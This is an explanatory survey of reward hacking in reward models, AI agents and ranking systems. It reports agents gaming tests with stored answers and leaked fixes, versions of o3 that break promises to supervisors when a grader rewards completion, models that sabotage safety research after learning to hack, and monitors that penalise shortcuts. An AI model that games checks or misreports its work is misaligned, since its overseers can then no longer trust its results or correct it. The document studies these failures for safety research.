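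A developer might try to avoid the problem with a proxy that is safe to optimize no matter how strongly a system is trained on it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property precisely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. The paper calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the expected proxy reward is higher for one and the expected true reward is higher for the other. With an unhackable proxy, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

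In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It leaves out only the kitchen's 1 point, which is never enough to reverse the owner's preference between two outcomes.

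The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy gives the first robot 0.5 points and the second 0.4, although their true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If these frequencies can vary continuously, two reward functions that weigh them differently will rank some pair of policies differently. A proxy is therefore unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy does not help, because they too can vary continuously.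 For any finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist if at least two of the policies behave differently.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single disagreement with the true reward makes a proxy hackable, even if that disagreement would never come up in training. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that a dishwashing proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so.

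*Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a weaker requirement, that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behavior of an existing policy, although the correlation may break down under optimization. According to the summary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the existing policy. This definition seems closer to what a company needs to know. In the earlier example, the scores of the twenty drafts have a correlation of 0.72 with the expert's marks, but always sending the top-scoring draft does worse than sending one at random, so the score is hackable in this sense too.

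### Errors that an agent seeks out

The scaling laws describe selection in which errors are found by chance. In best-of-n selection, an overrated answer can be picked only if the original model happens to write it. An agent that understands how its work is scored could look for an error deliberately, or create one by manipulating the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

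Kwa and colleagues used an algorithm to search for strings of text that a reward model overrates. The best string it found was so unlikely that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from its original version, for a reward gain of only 0.026. A limit on KL divergence would have stopped this attack. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and a capable agent might find errors in ordinary-looking text. Gao and colleagues note that very small, well-aimed changes to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a tight KL limit.

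The gold-model experiments also leave out errors in the labels, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Limiting divergence or collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not correct these mistakes.

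## Reward models in the training of chatbots

Raters' mistakes reach a chatbot through its reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model already trained on example answers. Raters compare answers to many prompts, and the developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. Some developers use another language model as the rater. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the reward model then inherits the rater model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

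### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output one number instead of text. The earlier formula for the chance that raters prefer the first of two answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Written in terms of the gap between the two scores, it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

For each pair of answers in the data, the reward model's penalty is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is the score it gives an answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty. Because every answer gets a single score, the formula cannot represent two groups of raters with opposite tastes.

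Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to maximize the reward model's score, r, usually minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The ideal solution gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

That exponential can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the chatbot originally writes the longer version half of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. With β at 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, the ideal solution writes the longer version 99.97% of the time. Even if raters choose the longer answer only 51% of the time, its share rises to 69%.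 Real training runs usually stop well short of the ideal solution, so the shift in practice is smaller.

Researchers have found this kind of amplification in real data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a mild length imbalance in the comparison data became a strong correlation between length and reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a bias toward answers that endorse the user's beliefs can pass from raters to the reward model and grow during training. Raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree does not remove it.

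The same arithmetic applies when raters want different things. If 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, the mathematically optimal solution gives almost everyone short answers. *Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on pairs of answers where both are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's criteria. The best model picked the right answer at most 76% of the time. Most of these tests withheld the user's history from the reward model, so part of the shortfall comes from missing information.

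### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested five openly available reward models. Four were recent, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth, from 2023, was built on an older language model called DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the team paired wrong answers to grade-school math problems with either a short correct answer or a version of that correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model would score the correct answer higher equally often in both cases. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated plainly. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, they took questions the reward model already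 got right and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Short correct answer outscores wrong one | Long correct answer outscores wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | User's wrong suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
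| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |

The 2023 model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong when the answers had similar lengths, and its 83.7% in the second column comes from a bias toward long text. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove this bias, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected, because the models now more often score short wrong answers above long correct ones. This result may not hold for other tasks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes reward models as often giving long answers high scores regardless of their helpfulness. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores also rose with length, though longer answers may sometimes deserve higher scores.

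When a question listed four possible answers in a sentence, the newer models also tended to do better if the correct one came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, the gap between putting the correct answer first and putting it last was 24 points on math problems and zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

The team also checked whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in the answers' rankings. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, with higher rewards for the style of some and lower rewards for the style of others.

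Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged these lists separately for answers that sounded unsure and for direct answers, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction, p. They then replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. They used separate directions for answer length and answer order.

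The correction shrank the penalty for sounding unsure to less than 4 points in every model. The gap between short and long correct answers fell from 25 points to about 6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but barely shrank for Skywork-Llama-8B. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, removing the bias also removed some useful information. On the math questions that Skywork-Llama-8B answered correctly, it scored the plain correct answer above the hesitant one every time before the correction, but only 60% of the time afterwards. When the team used the length-corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to math problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, a small gain given how large the bias looked in the controlled test.

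The same treatment worked less well on sycophancy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, on the mixed reasoning tasks, the correction cut the share of wrong suggestions that won from 36.5% to 16.0%. But where the reward model was wrong and the user right, the share of correct suggestions that won also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Users are often right, so agreement with the user is partly a legitimate clue, and removing it discards useful information along with the bias. The team expects style bias to be hard to fix with simple corrections for a similar reason, because style is mixed up with content.

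Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots on their corrected reward models, and a correction can have different effects once training starts. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026), a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers as intended, but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training had shifted from one flaw in the reward to another. The paper also proves that a correction that works, one that goes too far and one that only shifts the problem can produce identical results on fixed test data, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

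### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that began with a reward and spread through several versions of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

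The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions called for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as a non-Nerdy answer.

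OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were, or specify whether the signal came from a trained reward model or another kind of scorer.

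The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers written under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one kind of answer to the other, which can happen because the same model writes both.

The habit also entered later training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Goblins in those answers made the next model more likely to write about goblins, and some of its answers could later become examples too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

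OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The evidence that the reward signal favored creature words is fairly direct, but the evidence for transfer is weaker. It consists of two trends that rose together, and OpenAI did not report a comparison run trained without the reward. Transfer is still the most natural explanation. Testing the signal on its own might well have missed the problem, since the signal was meant to reward playfulness and creature metaphors are playful. The tic did little harm, but flattery favored by a reward signal could spread in the same way, and OpenAI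 had already had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Why test scores predict only part of the result

RewardBench 2 is among the most careful tests of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, math and safety. In most of them, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Even so, its scores predicted the results of best-of-n selection much better than the results of reinforcement learning.

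The 17 reinforcement-learning runs all started from the same chatbot, Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 points on nine tests of ability. The best run ended above 60.3, the score of a version that Tulu's developers had trained on similar comparisons without a separate reward model. Top-scoring reward models often failed to help when their lineage differed from the chatbot's, and the difference could be modest. Some came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but was trained differently afterward. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to writing style could explain part of the lineage effect.

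A second reason for the weak link is that accuracy tests measure only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, whose true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Another scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, which reverses B and C. In the simplest version of the mathematics, true quality at first rises 25 times as fast with the second model, because it scores A far below the other two. But if training continued to the end, the first model would lead the chatbot to write only C, while the second would lead it to write only B, which is no better than its average at the start.

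In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model, however accurate, trains a chatbot slowly if its reward variance is low, meaning that it gives similar scores to the answers that chatbot is likely to write. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so it is 10 times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

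Razin and colleagues trained a small chatbot with several reward models and used another reward model as the standard of true quality. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair of answers correctly, but the team had deliberately squeezed its scores together, giving it low variance. It improved the chatbot more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only about 60% to 75% of pairs correctly. Because multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant changes their variance, the team first put the models on a common scale. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Combining variance and accuracy gave the best prediction,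 with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every chatbot. When the team paired four public reward models with chatbots from two families, the best reward model differed between chatbots. Shang and colleagues accounted for this in their adjusted measure of accuracy. It ignores a misranked answer if the answer's score is below the chatbot's current average, because training is unlikely to make such an answer more common.

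A reward model can also be more accurate on a benchmark than when training a chatbot, because benchmarks mostly contain other models' answers rather than the chatbot's own. In Razin's experiments, a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the chatbot it was meant to train. Reward models with this gap trained chatbots poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

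A reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Some newer reward models write an explanation before choosing between two answers. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point, and used each to train the same chatbot. The chatbot improved with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its abilities collapsed while its reward kept rising.

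Reward models can choose the better reply but give an unsound reason for it. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a reward model correctly chose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but justified its choice by citing the reply's bullet points. A chatbot trained on such verdicts can earn more reward by adding bullet points than by showing more sympathy.

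Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's verdict as correct only if its explanation was also sound. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained chatbots, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The team also trained reward models to meet the stricter standard, and the resulting chatbots averaged 61.7 points on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when the reward model was trained on verdicts alone. The correlations are based on a handful of reward models, several of them the team's own. The team used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to prepare the reference explanations and to judge whether the reward models' explanations matched them, although they checked its judgments against people's. The method also assumes that a written explanation reflects what determined the verdict, which may not always be true.

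### What benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test is useful if it screens out bad reward models, even if it can't identify the best one. Malik and colleagues take this view, and call a good score necessary but not sufficient for strong results in reinforcement learning. In their 17 runs, benchmark scores roughly identified the weakest reward models but did not help distinguish between the decent ones.

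Research on reward variance also supports using accuracy benchmarks to judge reward models. Of the four public reward models in Razin's comparison, the least accurate had the highest variance. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but true quality did not rise to match, and its low benchmark score would have been a reason to expect this. Chatbots trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true quality while diverging less from the original chatbot. The case for accuracy is stronger for best-of-n selection, because a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer available.

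Better test design can make the screening more reliable. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) recommend using pairs of answers that differ as little as possible except in correctness, making many comparisons per reward model, and including answers from a wide range of language models. They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization, because the benchmarks that tracked it most closely were worse at predicting some other results of training.

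Running a benchmark also takes far less compute than reinforcement learning, so it makes sense to use benchmarks to discard the weakest candidate reward models and then try the rest in short training runs with the chatbot. Someone then has to read what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's users and staff noticed the goblins in ChatGPT's answers months before the company traced them to a reward signal.

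## Tests and graders in the training of AI agents

When a computer can check the result of a task, developers can train a model with that check instead of a learned reward model. They often do this with agents, which are language models that work in many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. The agent attempts each task several times, and the check's scores, called verifiable rewards, serve as its reward in reinforcement learning.

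Developers can check an agent's work during training in several ways. Answer matching compares the agent's final answer with a stored correct one. Unit tests run the agent's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. When a task has no single right answer, another language model can grade the work, often using a list of criteria.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team makes many of its programming tasks from past repairs to public software projects. The team undoes a repair and asks the agent to fix the problem again. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

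### Three tests and three stored answers

Suppose the task is to write a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. Three tests check that IV gives 4, XIX gives 19 and XC gives 90. A function that contains only these three answers passes every test and fails on every other numeral.

The same tests can work well on genuine attempts. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 64 are correct, 35 are genuine attempts with a mistake, and one is the function with stored answers. If the tests catch 30 of the 35 mistakes, 70 programs pass, and 64 of those work. A developer who picks a passing program at random therefore has a 91% chance of getting one that works.

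Training on the tests makes stored answers more common, because they pass every time while genuine attempts pass about 70% of the time. If stored answers grow to half of all attempts and the genuine attempts stay as good as before, the pass rate rises from 70% to 85%, while the share of programs that work falls from 64% to 32%. Training can also improve the genuine attempts, and stored answers would lose their advantage if genuine attempts always passed, so the risk is greatest on tasks the agent cannot yet solve reliably. Testing a thousand random numerals would make stored answers fail, but the developer would need a correct converter to check the results against, and most new software has no such reference.

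Answer matching, which checks only the final answer, cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess or a copied answer. Language-model graders can reward work that looks good even when it isn't. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team trained agents to build web pages and had a model grade the code and screenshots. The agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A grader that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this problem and led to better pages on held-out tasks.

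Some tests are wrong. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the instructions or expected a typo in the output. An honest solution fails these tests, so training can reward only attempts that fit the test instead of the instructions.

### Training with and without safeguards

When a task comes from a public project, the original repair may still be available to the agent. The Qwen team removed the copies it knew of from the agent's working environment, and added a rule that blocked suspicious requests and told the agent they were prohibited. Its report on Qwen3-Coder-Next compares training curves with and without this rule on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Without the rule, the agent found new ways to look up the original repair as it became more capable. When the rule was in place, the agent learned to work on problems for longer,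 and its average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns. Staff who read the attempts found that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

*The Verification Horizon* gives more precise figures for a later safeguard. During training, a monitor examined the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward if the agent had looked for an existing solution. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

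| Result of the attempt | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A company that compared only pass rates would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, although that agent solved far fewer problems without shortcuts. Late in its training, the number of successes not flagged as shortcuts fell sharply, while its pass rate could remain high. The figures probably make the monitored agent look somewhat better than it was, because the same kind of monitor was used both to train it and to count its shortcuts, and any shortcut the monitor missed counts as a clean success.

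Other training projects have had the same problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes agents increasingly looking up known fixes in environments that still contained them, and *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied existing code from several places in their environments. Both teams then removed the leaked solutions.

### Measuring how often agents hack

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, analyzing logs and speeding up programs. Each job could be done honestly, but the environment also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or altering the code that measures the result. The instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Automatic rules flagged attempts that used a shortcut. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and found that 47 had been flagged correctly.

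The share of flagged attempts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples and hacked in 0.6% of attempts, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning and hacked in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four types of job. This difference supports the idea that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but it does not isolate the cause because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

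Every model hacked more on harder versions of the jobs with the same shortcuts available. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rates for the two Claude models rose from zero to between 1% and 2%. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. This fits the Roman numeral example, where the shortcut helps only as long as honest work often fails.

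Thaman also tested a better-protected environment, with stricter checks and less access to files that the agent did not need. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts on average, while the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Developers can evidently remove many shortcuts with little effect on legitimate work, though Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler shortcuts.

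These rates are a poor guide to how often agents hack in general, because they depend heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents were also much more likely to hack if they had done so before in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where they played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones.

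### Whether more capable models hack more

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking without looking for particular shortcuts. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The written instructions required each feature to work separately and all the features to work together. Agents could see the tests for separate features, but not the tests for features working together. The paper defined the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

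Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for weaker models and tended to be larger on bigger tasks. In the most striking case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Its final version was a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded that compiler because the stored answers scored higher on the visible tests.

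*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the opposite, with stronger models generally cheating more. Its tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

The two benchmarks measure different things. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare in their data. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A weak programmer who was not trying to cheat could produce the same gap, so the gap partly measures lack of skill. The tests in *ImpossibleBench* cannot be passed honestly, so a more skilled agent can use its extra skill only to cheat.

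Thaman's results suggest that training matters more than capability alone. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of the standard jobs (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus had no detected hacks and o3 had one of the highest hacking rates. Developers may find it more useful that both benchmarks expose problems that a high pass rate would hide. Showing agents more tests does not reliably fix these problems. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

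### Favoring the grader over people

An agent trained on many different checks could learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect, because an agent that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what the model had learned about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

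The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

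| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was thus very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader, even though leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The team found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and an invented European law changed little.

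Training a model to cheat increased its response to a grader's supposed preference. In one test of programming style, reversing that preference changed the behavior of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average. The change was 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on unit tests. The documents did not mention the cheating, so this version had apparently learned something broader than how to cheat on those tests.

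The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The released o3 may have behaved differently, because the versions studied had no safety training. Training on artificial documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that good behavior on a graded test will continue where the model expects different grading, or none.

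### From hacked tests to wider misbehavior

Reward hacking can also lead to harm outside the graded task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about possible hacks and trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with loopholes. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research, although the training tasks had rewarded only passing tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow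 kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior of many kinds.

Anthropic's team then tried ordinary safety training based on human feedback. Rogero reports that this removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar pattern by training models to imitate examples. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and insecure code. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, the model gave harmful or deceptive answers to fewer than 0.4% of a set of general questions. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answers in a code-like format. Misbehavior in code-like settings also persisted after further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful examples. Safety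 training may therefore teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble that training.

Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable in this task, and they remove that instruction before people use the model. The model still learns to hack, but it is following instructions when it does. One explanation is that training is then less likely to link cheating with disobedience or bad intentions, though researchers do not fully understand why the method works.

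Jose and Stastny reproduced the problem and the remedy in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the instructions described the loopholes. Models that learned to hack became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which they could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but they scored about as well in these scenarios as models that had never learned to hack.

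The timing of the message seems to matter. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had not received the documents.

Other tests of inoculation prompting have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that the method reduced hacking only partially and inconsistently, and Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which it did not measurably reduce wider misbehavior. The method can also leave the misbehavior dormant. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, found that an instruction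 about writing code could bring the misbehavior back. Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could do this. Their models learned from examples instead of through reinforcement learning, and the effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning.

The Anthropic study has limits too. Because the researchers supplied information about the hacks, it shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating. Much of the evidence also comes from test scenarios, where a model may behave differently than in real use. Jose and Stastny's replication has the same limits, but they also trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, and those models did not develop the wider misbehavior. Closing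 a known loophole is therefore safer than inoculating against it, so inoculation is mainly useful for loopholes that developers have not found.

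## Rankers and scores that change the data they learn from

A scoring model in regular use creates a feedback loop, in which actions based on its scores change the data later used to compute the scores or retrain the model. This can happen without anyone exploiting the score. OpenAI's goblins spread through such a loop when one model's answers became training examples for the next.

Social media feeds are the most familiar case. A ranker predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or share each post, and the platform sorts the posts by these predictions, which researchers call engagement ranking. The user reacts to some of the posts near the top, and the platform retrains the ranker on those reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten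 kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

Suppose two news stories are equally interesting, but the one on top gets twice as many clicks because people see it first. The platform happens to put story A on top, and A gets 200 clicks while B gets 100. A ranker trained on these clicks predicts twice as many clicks for A as for B and keeps A on top. The next day's clicks also split two to one, so the ranker passes a test on new data. Swapping the stories for a day would reveal the mistake, but a platform that always puts the highest-scoring story first never swaps them.

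Position had a milder effect in an experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). Moving a news item up one place in a list of ten made a click about 9% more likely, so the same item is about 2.2 times as likely to get a click at the top as at the bottom.

### Predictions that change outcomes

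In the example of the two stories, the ranking changed what the platform recorded but not what users liked. A score can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions that do this performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more for each percentage point of predicted risk, which raises the actual default rate by 0.4 points. The bank first predicts 6%, and 8.4% of the borrowers default (6 + 0.4 × 6). The retrained model predicts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome settle at 10%.

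Perdomo and colleagues describe this process in general terms. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case z. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_next = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_current).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. In the loan example, the stable prediction is 10%.

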